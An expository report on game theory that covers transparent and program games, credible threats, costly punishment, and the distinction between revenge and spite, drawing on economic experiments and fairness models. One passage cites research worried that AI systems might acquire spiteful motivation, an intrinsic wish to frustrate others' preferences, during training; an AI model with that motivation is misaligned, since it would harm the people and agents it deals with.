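# Retaliation between agents that can predict one another, and whether spite can be rational

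## Games in which players can predict one another

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Much of it deals with cooperation, and with the fact that a person can often gain more by accepting help and giving none back. Someone treated this way may retaliate, which means responding to perceived bad treatment with harm of any kind. A shopkeeper retaliates when she stops giving credit to a customer who never pays, and a man retaliates when he spends his savings on suing his neighbour over a hedge. Refusing credit costs the shopkeeper nothing, but the lawsuit leaves both neighbours poorer, so it is harder to see why a rational person would bring it.

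One possible reason is that other people can predict the retaliation. If the neighbour had been certain of a lawsuit, he might never have planted the hedge. Game theorists study such cases as transparent games, in which players can learn, fully or in part, what the others will decide before acting themselves. Economists and philosophers disagree about how much this predictability justifies. Some think it can make retaliation rational even when it harms the retaliator, and a few have asked whether someone could even benefit from wanting another person to be harmed for its own sake.

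### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Most discussions start from the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells. A prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, both get token sentences on a lesser charge. Each prisoner does better to confess whatever the other does, yet both would prefer joint silence to joint confession.

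Suppose Ann and Ben each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. Defecting changes neither payoff. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) describes the game this way for any case where the other player gains more than the cooperator loses. In each cell below, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
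|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann gets 2 for cooperating and 3 for defecting. If Ben defects, she gets −1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Defecting gives her 1 more whatever Ben does, which means it strictly dominates cooperating. The same is true for Ben. Two self-interested players will therefore both defect and get 0 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated. "Self-interested" here means only that a player wants the highest number for herself and doesn't care about the other player's.

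In a Nash equilibrium, no player could gain by changing only her own choice. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. A player who switched from it to cooperation would drop from 0 to −1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could move from 2 to 3 by defecting. An equilibrium can therefore be bad for everyone in it. Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded their game as a counterexample to the view that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

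### A punishment that nobody would carry out

The game can have a second stage. Once Ann and Ben have seen each other's moves, either may give up 1 to reduce the other's payoff by 3. The punisher does not receive the 3. This is costly punishment, which means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's because of what that player did. If Ann cooperated and Ben defected, their payoffs are −1 and 3. If Ann then punishes him, their payoffs become −2 and 0.

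If Ben were sure that a cooperating Ann would punish him for defecting, he would expect 0 from defection and 2 from cooperation, so he would cooperate. But Ann has no reason to punish him, as we can see by working through the game from its end (backward induction). At the second stage, both have already chosen whether to cooperate, and nothing comes after. Paying 1 to punish Ben makes Ann poorer by 1 whatever he does, and she has no interest in what he loses, so she keeps her money. Ben reasons the same way and keeps his. At the first stage, each can foresee this and disregard the punishment option, so they play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and both defect.

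Backward induction is disputed in long games. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that applying it to a Prisoner's Dilemma of many rounds requires each player to keep expecting rational play from someone who has just played irrationally many times. The argument here requires only that Ben believe Ann cares about her own payoff and can do the subtraction.

A credible threat is one that the threatener would have reason to carry out if the occasion arose. Ann would have no such reason, so her threat is not credible. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, that the threatener has to act only if the threat fails. The action would harm the threatener, who may by then have no incentive to take it. An opponent who understands this will ignore the threat.

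Nash equilibrium is too weak a concept to reveal the problem. Suppose that Ann and Ben both follow the policy "cooperate, then punish the other player if they defected", where a policy is a rule saying what to do in every situation that might arise. Each gets 2. If Ben alone switches to defection, he gains 3 but loses 3 to Ann's punishment, which leaves him with 0. He therefore has no reason to switch, and neither does Ann, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium. But the punishment is off the path of play, meaning that it is never carried out if both players follow the equilibrium. It therefore doesn't lower either player's payoff, however foolish it would be to carry it out.

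In 1975 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. It requires the policies to be best replies to each other from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Ann's policy fails this standard at the point where Ben has just defected, because punishing him would leave her at −2, while not punishing would leave her at −1.

If Ben knew that Ann was willing to punish, he would treat her better, and she would get 2 where a self-interested player gets 0. But whenever she actually punishes, she loses 1 and gains nothing, and she cannot become willing to do that simply by announcing that she is.

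Military strategists have dealt with this problem by removing the choice. Slantchev discusses machinery that retaliates automatically, and armies that burn the bridges behind them so that they cannot retreat. In his example of a crisis between two states, a state that first destroys its own option of backing down gets a payoff of 1, compared with an expected −0.2 if it keeps the option. He adds that the restriction must be both irreversible and observable. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday device that no one can stop, but the device cannot deter the Americans because they have not been told about it. Ann has no such device. She may have a character that would make her retaliate, but whether it can deter Ben depends on whether he can see it.

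### Seeing a move and seeing how someone decides

The players in the game with punishment can already see each other's moves, but an example from the philosopher David Hume shows why this is not enough. Two farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each would gain from the other's help. But the farmer whose corn ripens second knows that once his neighbour's harvest is in, the neighbour will have no reason to return the help. He therefore doesn't help in the first place, and both harvests suffer.

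Suppose Ben moves after seeing what Ann has done, with the payoffs above. If she cooperated, he gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If she defected, he gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. He defects either way. Ann foresees this, so she defects too.

Now suppose Ann can tell in advance that Ben will copy whatever move she makes. She would get 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so she would cooperate, and Ben would get 2 as well. Ben benefits from Ann's being able to predict that he will copy her, although once she had cooperated, he would do even better by defecting.

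The clearest case of players predicting one another is a program game, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other programs and then chooses an action. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also counts company bylaws and constitutions as programs if the other side can inspect them. It defines degrees of transparency by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Transparency is full if the distribution identifies the opponent's program exactly, and absent, as in an ordinary game, if the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits. Some pairs of programs cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma and are in program equilibrium, meaning that neither player has a reason to submit a different program.

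The philosopher David Gauthier applied a similar idea to people whose dispositions are visible to others. His "constrained maximizers" cooperate with people they recognise as similarly disposed. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises the argument for becoming one, which is that the disposition brings the highest utility a person can practically attain in dealings with others who have it. A straight maximizer, by contrast, does whatever best serves her own ends on each occasion. Sobel's *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (2020) examines Gauthier's comparison of the two types for transparent agents. People often predict one another successfully even though they are not fully transparent, and firms and governments that have to deliberate in public may be easier to read than individuals.

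Full transparency also creates a logical difficulty. If Ann's rule is "do the same as Ben" and Ben's is "do the opposite of Ann", no pair of moves satisfies both rules. If both rules are "do the same as the other", two pairs do, and nothing determines which occurs. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* calls complete transparency of decision procedures logically inconsistent and offers a model of partial transparency instead. The game theorist Nigel Howard had earlier avoided the difficulty by arranging conditional strategies in levels, so that a player may respond only to strategies from the level below. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium at the third level, where one player copies and the other cooperates only with a copier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reasonably asks who decides which level the players are on, and why anyone should expect a player to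 keep to a visible intention when the player would gain by abandoning it. The second problem doesn't arise for programs, because a program runs as written. The logical difficulty remains in another form, since two programs that each wait for the other's answer may never produce one. Duclaux and colleagues therefore allow only programs that are certain to finish.

*Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) avoids the hierarchy by making a weaker assumption, that players are translucent. Translucent players believe that if they change their minds, the others might change theirs too. In the paper's example, each of two firms can sue the other for a small gain *r*, and a firm that is sued loses a much larger sum *p*. Each firm must first discuss its plans with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm believes that its rival would respond to a leak by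 suing too, it expects suing to bring a gain of *r* and a loss of ε*p*, so it does not sue when ε*p* is greater than *r*.

The same reasoning works for Ann. If she expects Ben to cooperate unless he learns of a planned defection, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 3(1 − ε), so she cooperates when the chance of a leak exceeds one third. Capraro and Halpern also allow for doubt about whether the other player would have cooperated. Let α be the probability that Ben detects a switch to defection, and β the probability that he cooperates if he detects nothing. Cooperating is then worth 3β − 1 to Ann, and defecting is worth 3β(1 − α), so she should cooperate only if αβ is greater than one third. If she puts β at 80 percent, the chance of detection must be above about 42 percent for her to cooperate.

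Ben's part in this is conditional defection, which means defecting against a player because one sees or predicts that she will defect. His threat is credible without any special resolve, because against a defector he gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Translucency can therefore support cooperation without anyone being willing to punish at a loss to themselves, but it does not resolve the puzzle about costly punishment.

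With programs, visible dispositions and leaky intentions, Ben's action depends on how Ann decides, or she believes that it does, so she has to count his reaction among the consequences of her decision. Even her plans for situations that never arise can matter, because he may respond to the plans. Once Ben has acted and Ann has seen it, nothing she decides can change what he did. Capraro and Halpern use this difference to explain an experiment by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, in which 90 percent of people defected when they knew the other player's choice and only 63 percent when they did not. A player who knows the other's choice doesn't have to worry that leaked intentions will change it. The explanation fits the result but is far from proven. Subjects in such experiments usually play anonymously over computers, where there are no tells, so the explanation works only if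 people carry over beliefs from everyday life. Capraro and Halpern themselves expect that several other factors contribute.

Players can also predict one another simply because they think alike. Suppose that Ben thinks so much like Ann that their moves match with probability *q*. Her expected payoff is 2*q* − (1 − *q*) given that she cooperates and 3(1 − *q*) given that she defects, so cooperating has the higher expected payoff when *q* exceeds two thirds. Those who accept this calculation treat Ann's choice as evidence of Ben's and conclude that she should cooperate. Their opponents reply that she should defect, because her choice does not cause his and defecting gives her 1 more whatever he does. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if he expected the chooser to leave a further thousand dollars untouched.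 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both views still have committed defenders. Ann is in a similar position after Ben has defected against her, because he has already predicted whether she would punish him, and punishing him now cannot change that prediction.

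## Withholding cooperation, costly punishment, revenge and spite

If Ann punishes Ben anyway, she may hope that he will behave better tomorrow, she may just want him to suffer for what he did, or she may enjoy seeing other people lose, whoever they are. In each case, an observer sees only that Ann lost 1 and Ben lost 3. But her reason matters, because an argument that justifies one reason may not justify the others.

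Withholding is refusing to cooperate when the refuser loses nothing by it. Costly punishment requires the punisher to give something up. Taking revenge is harming someone out of vengefulness, which means valuing harm to a perceived wrongdoer for its own sake. Spite is the broader motive of valuing the frustration of another's preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions, so vengefulness is one kind of spite. Withholding and costly punishment are acts, while vengefulness and spite are motives for them, so a single act can be both costly punishment and revenge.

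### Two tests

Two tests help to tell these apart. The cost test is whether the harm costs the agent anything, and the futility test is whether the agent would still want the harm if it changed nobody's behaviour.

Suppose Ann predicts that Ben will defect, so she defects too. Ben gets 0 instead of the 3 that her cooperation would have given him, and Ann gets 1 more than she would have by cooperating. Defecting against a predicted defector is therefore only withholding cooperation, not costly punishment. Ann would do it even if she had no feelings about Ben.

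In other circumstances, merely refusing to cooperate can be costly punishment. Suppose Ann knows that Ben will copy her move, but she defects because he cheated her last year. Each of them gets 0 instead of 2, so Ann has given up 2 in order to take 2 from Ben.

At the second stage of the game, harming Ben always lowers Ann's own payoff, and only the futility test can show why she would do it. Suppose the two will play again tomorrow, and that punishing Ben today would lead both of them to cooperate then. Ann would lose 1 today but get 2 tomorrow instead of 0, so punishing him would leave her better off. Now suppose Ben is moving abroad and they will never meet again. If Ann no longer wants to punish him, she only wanted better treatment. If she still punishes him, knowing that it will change nobody's behaviour, she wants the harm itself.

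Let *v* be the value that Ann places on each unit Ben loses, measured in units of her own payoff. Punishing him is then worth 3*v* − 1 to her, so she punishes when *v* is greater than one third. If Ann is self-interested, *v* is 0. If she is vengeful, *v* is positive only towards people she thinks have done wrong, and if she is generally spiteful, it is positive towards everyone. The futility test cannot distinguish vengefulness from general spite, since either could lead Ann to punish Ben with nothing to gain. To distinguish them, we have to see how she treats someone who has done nothing wrong.

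| | Does the harm cost the agent anything? | Would the agent want the harm if it changed nobody's behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | No | Not necessarily; the agent may only want to avoid the cost of cooperating |
| Costly punishment as a deterrent | Yes | No |
| Revenge | Usually | Yes, if the target seems to have done wrong |
| General spite | Usually | Yes, whoever the target is |

### Competing definitions of spite

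The biologist W. D. Hamilton defined a behaviour as spiteful, regardless of motive, if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the animal that performs it and the animal it harms. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) uses the same definition and measures fitness by the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. Under Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours a behaviour when −*C* + *RB* is greater than zero, where *C* is the cost to the actor, *B* is the benefit to the recipient and *R* is the genetic relatedness between them. Spite has a positive *C* and a negative *B*, so selection can favour it only if *R* is also negative. If an animal gives up one surviving offspring to deprive another of three, *R* must be below −1/3. A negative *R* means the victim is genetically less similar to the actor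 than the bystanders who gain from the reduced competition are.

Much harmful behaviour is not spiteful in this sense, because it benefits the actor. Some biologists had proposed that animals spitefully hold larger territories than they need, to keep resources from others. Patel and colleagues reworked the model behind this proposal and found that the behaviour evolves only because the holder's own offspring face less competition, so they classify it as selfish. Other biologists use "spite" more loosely. *The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* calls harm that raises the actor's own fitness "weak" spite, and harm that lowers it "strong" spite.

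If we count payoffs instead of offspring, Ann's punishment of Ben is spiteful in Hamilton's sense when she never gets her 1 back. This is true whatever her reasons, even if she mistakenly hoped to improve him and had no wish to see him suffer.

In the theory of fair division, which studies how to share goods among people who value them differently, spite is a kind of preference. A spiteful player values an allocation less the more the others get out of it. Suppose one person cuts a cake and another chooses a piece. The chooser slightly prefers the vanilla half but takes the chocolate half because she knows the cutter loves chocolate. Her choice leaves her with cake she likes less, and it is spiteful even if the cutter did nothing to offend her.

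Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it has an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences. They are concerned with AI systems that might acquire this motivation in training, but their definition applies equally well to people and is the one used here. Their three examples are generalised spite, directed at other agents in general; vengefulness, directed at agents who seem to have wronged the spiteful agent or violated a norm; and group-specific spite, directed at members of a particular group. They distinguish vengefulness from punishing norm violations for instrumental reasons, as the futility test does. Their definition doesn't require the agent to sacrifice anything, so someone who would ruin a stranger just to see him ruined is spiteful even if he loses nothing by doing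 it.

Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, separate Hamilton's evolutionary spite from psychological spite, in which the harm is an end in itself. They describe chimpanzees in one experiment as punishing and capuchin monkeys in another as spiteful. The chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food after the partner had stolen from them, while the capuchins were equally likely to do so however the partner had come to have more. The capuchins do seem to have cared about something other than theft. But the chimpanzees' behaviour would look the same whether they wanted to discourage thieves or just wanted thieves to go hungry. They could therefore have been vengeful, which would make them spiteful too on Macé and colleagues' definition.

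Whether "rational spite" is a contradiction depends on how one defines spite. Suppose that a rational agent chooses whatever best serves her own ends, whatever those are. If spite meant harming someone in a way that set back those ends overall, no rational agent could knowingly act out of spite. Hamilton's definition instead measures the actor's loss in offspring, and people have ends other than leaving descendants, so an act can be spiteful in his sense and still be rational. The contradiction appears only if one assumes that the agent cares about nothing but her own fitness or, when economists borrow the definition, her own money.

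The definitions based on preferences don't settle whether spite is rational. If Ann's *v* is one half, she values Ben's loss of 3 at 1.5. Punishing him lowers her own payoff by 1, so it is the rational choice given what she wants. But it still leaves her materially poorer, and whether she is better off for having such a preference is a separate question.

### Telling revenge from spite in the laboratory

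In ordinary life these motives usually occur together. A person who has been cheated has lost something, is now poorer than the cheat and may have to deal with him again. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, designed an experiment to separate some of these motives. They call subjects spiteful if the subjects place a negative value on other people's payoffs whether or not those people behaved fairly, which corresponds to general spite. By "retaliation" they mean the desire to harm those who acted unfairly, which is called vengefulness here.

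In the main experiment, 213 students in Zurich played a Prisoner's Dilemma in anonymous groups of three. Each player earned 36 tokens if all three cooperated and 20 if all three defected. A lone defector earned 44 and left the two cooperators with 24 each. A player gained 8 tokens by defecting, whatever the others did. Each player could then pay to reduce the earnings of either or both of the others, by up to 25 tokens each. The instructions used the term "deduction points" rather than "punishment". Players decided in advance how they would respond to each combination of choices the other two might have made.

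Falk and colleagues varied how much each token spent on punishment took from its target. In the high-sanction treatment, it took 2.5 tokens from a defector or 3⅓ from a cooperator. In the low-sanction treatment, it took exactly one token from either, so punishing left the difference between the two players' earnings unchanged. A player who wanted to get further ahead of the others or close an unfair gap therefore had no reason to punish in that treatment, but one who wanted a defector to suffer still did. The groups played only once, so nobody could secure better treatment later by punishing.

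The table gives the percentage of players who punished in each treatment.

| | High-sanction treatment | Low-sanction treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperators punishing defectors | 68.5 | 59.6 |
| Cooperators punishing cooperators | 6.8 | 0 |
| Defectors punishing defectors | 40.4 | 2.2 |
| Defectors punishing cooperators | 34.0 | 0 |

When punishment could widen the payoff gap, 19 of the 47 defectors punished other defectors and 16 punished cooperators. In the low-sanction treatment, where it could not, only one of the 46 defectors punished anybody. The cooperators hardly changed their behavior. Those who punished took about 8 tokens from defectors in both treatments, even though this meant spending roughly two and a half times as much in the low-sanction treatment.

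Falk and colleagues conclude that retaliation was the most important motive for punishment. General spite can't easily explain the cooperators' behavior, because they almost always spared other cooperators, and a person who dislikes other people's gains would be unlikely to cooperate. A wish for equality can't explain it either, since most cooperators punished defectors even when this left the inequality unchanged. Theories in which people compare their own payoff only with the group's average fit the results even less well, because they predict that punishers in the high-sanction treatment would target cooperators, who cost less to punish.

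The defectors' behavior is harder to understand because they had benefited from other people's cooperation without contributing, and had no obvious grievance against the cooperators they punished. Falk and colleagues infer that they wanted to increase the difference between their own earnings and the target's. But the price of punishment alone might explain why they stopped. A player who values each token another person loses at half a token of her own will punish when spending one token destroys 2.5 and stop when it destroys only one, even if she doesn't care about the difference in earnings.

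This spite may also have been less common than it first appeared. Falk and colleagues ran a check with 102 other students, who chose their punishments after seeing what the others had done. In this check, 17.4 percent of defectors punished cooperators, about half the earlier figure, while cooperators punished defectors almost twice as severely as before. The check used only the high-sanction prices, so the finding that defectors stop punishing at a one-to-one price rests on decisions that players made in advance.

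Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, found that selfish players sometimes punish at that price. They first identified free riders, who would contribute nothing to a common project however much others gave, and conditional cooperators, who would give more as others gave more. Both types then played a single round in which they could punish each other. At a one-to-one price, 39 percent of the free riders and 29 percent of the conditional cooperators punished people who had contributed less than they had, but the difference was not statistically significant. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier experiment in Zurich, where the defectors had given nothing. In the 2018 study, fear of punishment had led many of the free riders to contribute, so they had a grievance against those who gave less.

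Researchers still disagree about how much punishment is motivated by revenge and how much by dislike of being worse off. Raihani and McAuliffe (2012), in *Human punishment is motivated by inequity aversion, not a desire for reciprocity*, found that people punished cheats only when the cheating left the victim with less than the cheat. Marczyk (2017), in *Human punishment is not primarily motivated by inequality*, found that people did not reliably punish inequality that arose without loss to anyone, and argued that they respond mainly to someone inflicting a loss. A larger experiment with 2,426 American participants, *Punishment is strongly motivated by revenge and weakly motivated by inequity aversion* (2021), supports Marczyk's side.

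In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026), 2,010 people in Britain and the United States played six games in which another player might steal 20 pence. About 43 percent never punished anyone. Another 265 people punished exactly as they would if they wanted either to avoid having less than the thief or to make everyone's payoffs more equal. Only 11 fitted the pattern for revenge, but it was very demanding because it required people to punish a player even when a computer had made the decision to steal. The 15 people who punished only deliberate thefts from themselves counted as deterrers, although they would never meet the thief again, so some may have been vengeful. About two fifths of the participants fitted none of the patterns exactly, including some who punished theft in every game, whether or not they were the victims.

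Games played only once are an imperfect version of the futility test, because a punisher who will never meet the offender again may still hope that he learns to treat other people better. For this reason, *Examining Consequentialist Punishment Motives in One-Shot Social Dilemmas* questions the usual inference that punishment in such games must be retributive. Claessens and colleagues point to earlier experiments that were a stricter test, in which some people punished even though the target would never find out. This punishment couldn't teach the target anything, so these people probably wanted either the harm itself or the change in relative payoffs.

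General spite seems to be much rarer than vengefulness, at least when people also have a kinder option. Watson and colleagues let 346 people pay up to 10 points to raise or lower a stranger's score by three times as much. The price was the same as Ann's, but the stranger had done nothing to provoke them. About 66 percent raised the stranger's score, 25 percent left it alone and 8 percent lowered it. The 8 percent may be too high. Of the 16 spiteful participants who later answered a question about what they had done, only 9 correctly reported lowering the score, so the others were either confused or unwilling to admit it.

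## When an act counts as unkind

A vengeful Ann wants to harm Ben only if she thinks he has wronged her, so an account of vengefulness must include what she counts as a wrong. The size of her loss is a poor guide to this. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) reports an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which some proposers offered to keep 8 units and give away 2. Responders rejected 44.4 percent of these offers when the proposer's only alternative was to give 5 each, but 8.9 percent when his only alternative was to keep all 10. Dislike of inequality can't explain the difference, because an 8–2 split is equally unequal in both cases.

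Responders also accept lower offers when a computer picks them at random, as Blount found in 1995. Her experiment had flaws, including the deception of some participants, but López-Pérez notes that later research confirmed the pattern. People apparently judge an offer partly by what the proposer could have done instead, so they have no reason to resent a proposer who had no choice.

Whether an act is unkind also depends on what the player believed the other would do. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, discusses a game in which one player prefers the opera and the other prefers boxing, but each would rather go to either event together than be apart. Suppose that Ann ends up alone at the opera and Ben alone at the boxing. If Ben thought Ann was coming to the boxing, they ended up apart by mistake. If he knew she would be at the opera, he gave up his own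 pleasure to spoil hers. A fixed payoff for each outcome therefore cannot represent Ann's feelings, because when Ben goes to the boxing, she may want to join him if he expects her there and stay away if he doesn't.

### Rabin's measure of kindness

Rabin measures how kind Ann is to Ben by comparing what she gives him with what she could have given him, assuming that he makes the move she expects. Let *b* be the payoff that her move gives Ben, *h* the highest payoff that any of her moves would give him, and *m* the lowest. Some of her moves may be wasteful, meaning that another move would give at least one of them more and neither of them less. Let *l* be the lowest payoff he could get from her moves that are not wasteful. The midpoint, *e* = (*h* + *l*)/2, is what Rabin calls the equitable payoff. Ann's kindness is then

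*k* = (*b* − *e*) / (*h* − *m*).

Her kindness is how far she moves Ben's payoff above or below the midpoint, as a share of the whole range of payoffs she could have given him. If all her moves would give him the same payoff, her kindness is zero.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far, suppose Ann expects Ben to cooperate. She can give him 2 by cooperating or −1 by defecting, and neither move is wasteful. The midpoint is 0.5 and the range is 3, so cooperating scores (2 − 0.5)/3, or +1/2, and defecting scores (−1 − 0.5)/3, or −1/2. If she expects him to defect, she can give him 3 or 0, which again score +1/2 and −1/2. Ben's spoiling Ann's evening at the opera scores −1, the lowest possible, because he would have been better off joining her.

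Ann's utility, which she tries to maximise, is

*U* = *x* + *k*′(1 + *k*).

Here *x* is her material payoff, *k* is her kindness to Ben, and *k*′ is how kind she believes he is being to her. She works out *k*′ from what she thinks he is doing and what she thinks he expects her to do. She gains by being kind to him if *k*′ is positive and by being unkind if it is negative. The 1 in the formula doesn't affect her choices. Rabin includes it so that bad treatment leaves her worse off even after she has taken whatever revenge she can.

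In a fairness equilibrium, each player maximises this utility and everyone's beliefs are correct. To see whether mutual cooperation is one, we can multiply all the material payoffs by a number *X*. Ann believes that Ben is being kind, so *k*′ is 1/2. Cooperating gives her 2*X* + ½(1 + ½), or 2*X* + 3/4, and defecting gives her 3*X* + ½(1 − ½), or 3*X* + 1/4. She is willing to cooperate only if *X* is at most 1/2, so the payoffs must be at most half their original size. Betraying a kind partner lowers the fairness part of her utility by half a unit however large the payoffs are, so a large enough material gain outweighs it. In Rabin's own example, the material gain from defecting against a cooperator is 2*X* instead of *X*, so the limit is 1/4. Baumann and Baumann (2025), in *When Reciprocity is not Enough*, report the same limit for another version with that gain.

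Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at any scale. Each player now believes that the other is being unkind, so *k*′ is −1/2. Defecting gives Ann −1/4 and cooperating gives her −*X* − 3/4, which is always lower. Both her material interest and her resentment favour defecting.

The figure of one half cannot be applied directly to real money, because Rabin does not say what a unit of payoff is worth. He claims only that fairness matters less as the stakes rise. He expects most people to turn down 10 cents out of a dollar but to accept a million dollars out of ten million. This is plausible, but he offers it as an intuition, not a finding.

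The theory does explain why Ann would treat a cooperator differently from a defector, which simple altruism cannot. Cooperating always lowers Ann's payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 3, so an altruist who cooperated with a cooperator would cooperate with a defector too. If Ben can only cooperate, his kindness is zero, so a reciprocal Ann has no kindness to return and defects.

Baumann and Baumann added a round of costly punishment, in which a player can give up 1 to take 10 from the other. They found that cooperating and punishing only defectors is a fairness equilibrium at every scale of payoffs. Defecting and never punishing is also a fairness equilibrium, but only if the payoffs are at least 5/49 of their original size. At smaller stakes, two defectors resent each other enough to punish each other.

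Baumann and Baumann could not use reciprocity to explain why some people punish cooperators. Rabin proved that in a fairness equilibrium one player is never kind while the other is unkind, so the punishment cannot be one-sided. Two players also cannot cooperate and then punish each other, because anyone hostile enough to do that would gain more, and do more harm, by defecting instead of cooperating. Baumann and Baumann therefore give each player a fixed degree of altruism or sadism (general spite, in this report's terms) that doesn't depend on how the other behaves. Their model assumes that players know each other's types, but the participants in the experiments they wanted to explain did not.

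### Judging intentions as the game unfolds

Rabin's players choose complete policies at the start, so his theory, like Nash equilibrium, allows plans that nobody would carry out. Suppose Ann moves first and Ben sees her move. In one fairness equilibrium, Ann cooperates and Ben's policy is to cooperate whatever she does. If Ben repays unkindness, he has no reason to reward a defection, but Ann never defects, so this part of his policy never makes him worse off.

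In *A theory of sequential reciprocity*, Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger (2004) require players to revise their beliefs at each step of the game. Requiring only a best choice at every point would not be enough, because if Ann unexpectedly defected, Ben might go on believing that she was kind, and cooperating would then seem right to him. Under their condition, Ben treats every move Ann has made as deliberate, reassesses how kind she is, and makes his best choice given that assessment. A set of policies that meets this condition, with correct initial beliefs, is a sequential reciprocity equilibrium.

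Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger also measure kindness in units of payoff, without dividing by the range, and let some people care more about reciprocity than others. Utility becomes *x* + *Ykk*′, where *Y* is the player's sensitivity to reciprocity and is zero for a purely self-interested player.

Suppose Ann cooperates because she expects Ben to do the same. With the payoffs used here, she is giving him 2 when she could have given him 0. The midpoint is 1, so her kindness is 1. If Ben cooperates in return, he gives up 1 and Ann gets 3 more, which is worth 3*Y* to him. He therefore cooperates if his *Y* is above 1/3. If Ann defects, Ben is worse off than if she had cooperated, whatever he does next, so he regards her as unkind and defects. A reciprocal Ben copies Ann's move without any device to bind him, so one of Hume's farmers could rely on such a neighbour to return his help.

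Ann's kindness depends on what she expects Ben to do. If she cooperated while expecting him to defect, she would knowingly give him 3, and her kindness would be 1.5. His *Y* would then only have to exceed 2/9 for him to cooperate in return. If his *Y* is between 2/9 and 1/3, he would cooperate if Ann expected him to defect, but not if she expected him to cooperate. Neither expectation can be correct, so in equilibrium he cooperates with some probability between zero and one. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger prefer to interpret this probability as the share of people in his position who cooperate.

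Mutual suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose Ann believes that Ben expects her to defect and intends to defect in reply. She scores this as unkind, at −1.5. She knows that if she cooperated, he would too, and each would get 2. But denying him those 2 units is worth 3*Y* to her, so she defects, as he expected, if her *Y* is above 2/3.

The same method shows when Ann would carry out a costly punishment. Suppose the two moved at the same time, and Ben defected while she cooperated, expecting no punishment. He left her with −1 when he could have given her 2, so his kindness is −1.5. Taking 3 from him is worth 4.5*Y* to her and lowers her own payoff by 1, so she does it if her *Y* is above 2/9. The value *v* she places on each unit he loses is now 1.5*Y*, so it depends on how badly he treated her. If she thinks he foresaw the punishment, she resents him more, because he would have known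 that she would end up with −2 after punishing him. His kindness is then −2, and she punishes him if her *Y* is above 1/6.

### Punishing broken norms

López-Pérez thinks a simpler theory can explain most of the same behaviour. In his model, people are angry with those who break a norm, without needing to know what the offender intended. His norm favours outcomes with a high score. The score is the players' total payoff minus δ times the gap between the best-off and the worst-off, where δ is between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation scores 4, mutual defection scores 0, and one-sided cooperation scores 2 − 4δ. The norm therefore requires both Ann and Ben to cooperate.

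Selfish players ignore the norm. A principled player who breaks it feels shame, which lowers her utility by a fixed amount for each player who kept it. A principled player who keeps it while someone else breaks it feels anger, which lowers her utility by *a* times the payoff of the best-off offender, where *a* is at most 1. If Ben defects against a principled Ann who cooperated, her utility is −1 − 3*a* if she doesn't punish him and −2 if she punishes him by reducing his payoff to 0. She punishes him if *a* is above 1/3, the same threshold as for *v*.

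This theory also accounts for the 8–2 offers. Such an offer breaks the norm if the proposer could have offered 5–5, but it is the fairest available if his only alternative was to keep everything. Rabin's measure gives a similar answer. If the proposer expects the responder to accept, offering 2 scores −1/2 in the first case and +1/2 in the second.

The two approaches disagree in a case that López-Pérez uses against Rabin and against Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger. Suppose Ben can either give himself and Ann 2 each, or give her 2.1 and keep nothing. He chooses 2 each. On Rabin's measure, the midpoint for Ann is 2.05 and the range is 0.1, so Ben's kindness is −1/2, the same as for defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure gives only −0.05, but this still counts as unkind. López-Pérez's norm requires Ben to choose 2 each, so Ann has no reason to be angry. This is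 surely the better verdict, because the midpoint reflects what Ann could have received but not the fact that giving her another 0.1 would have left Ben with nothing.

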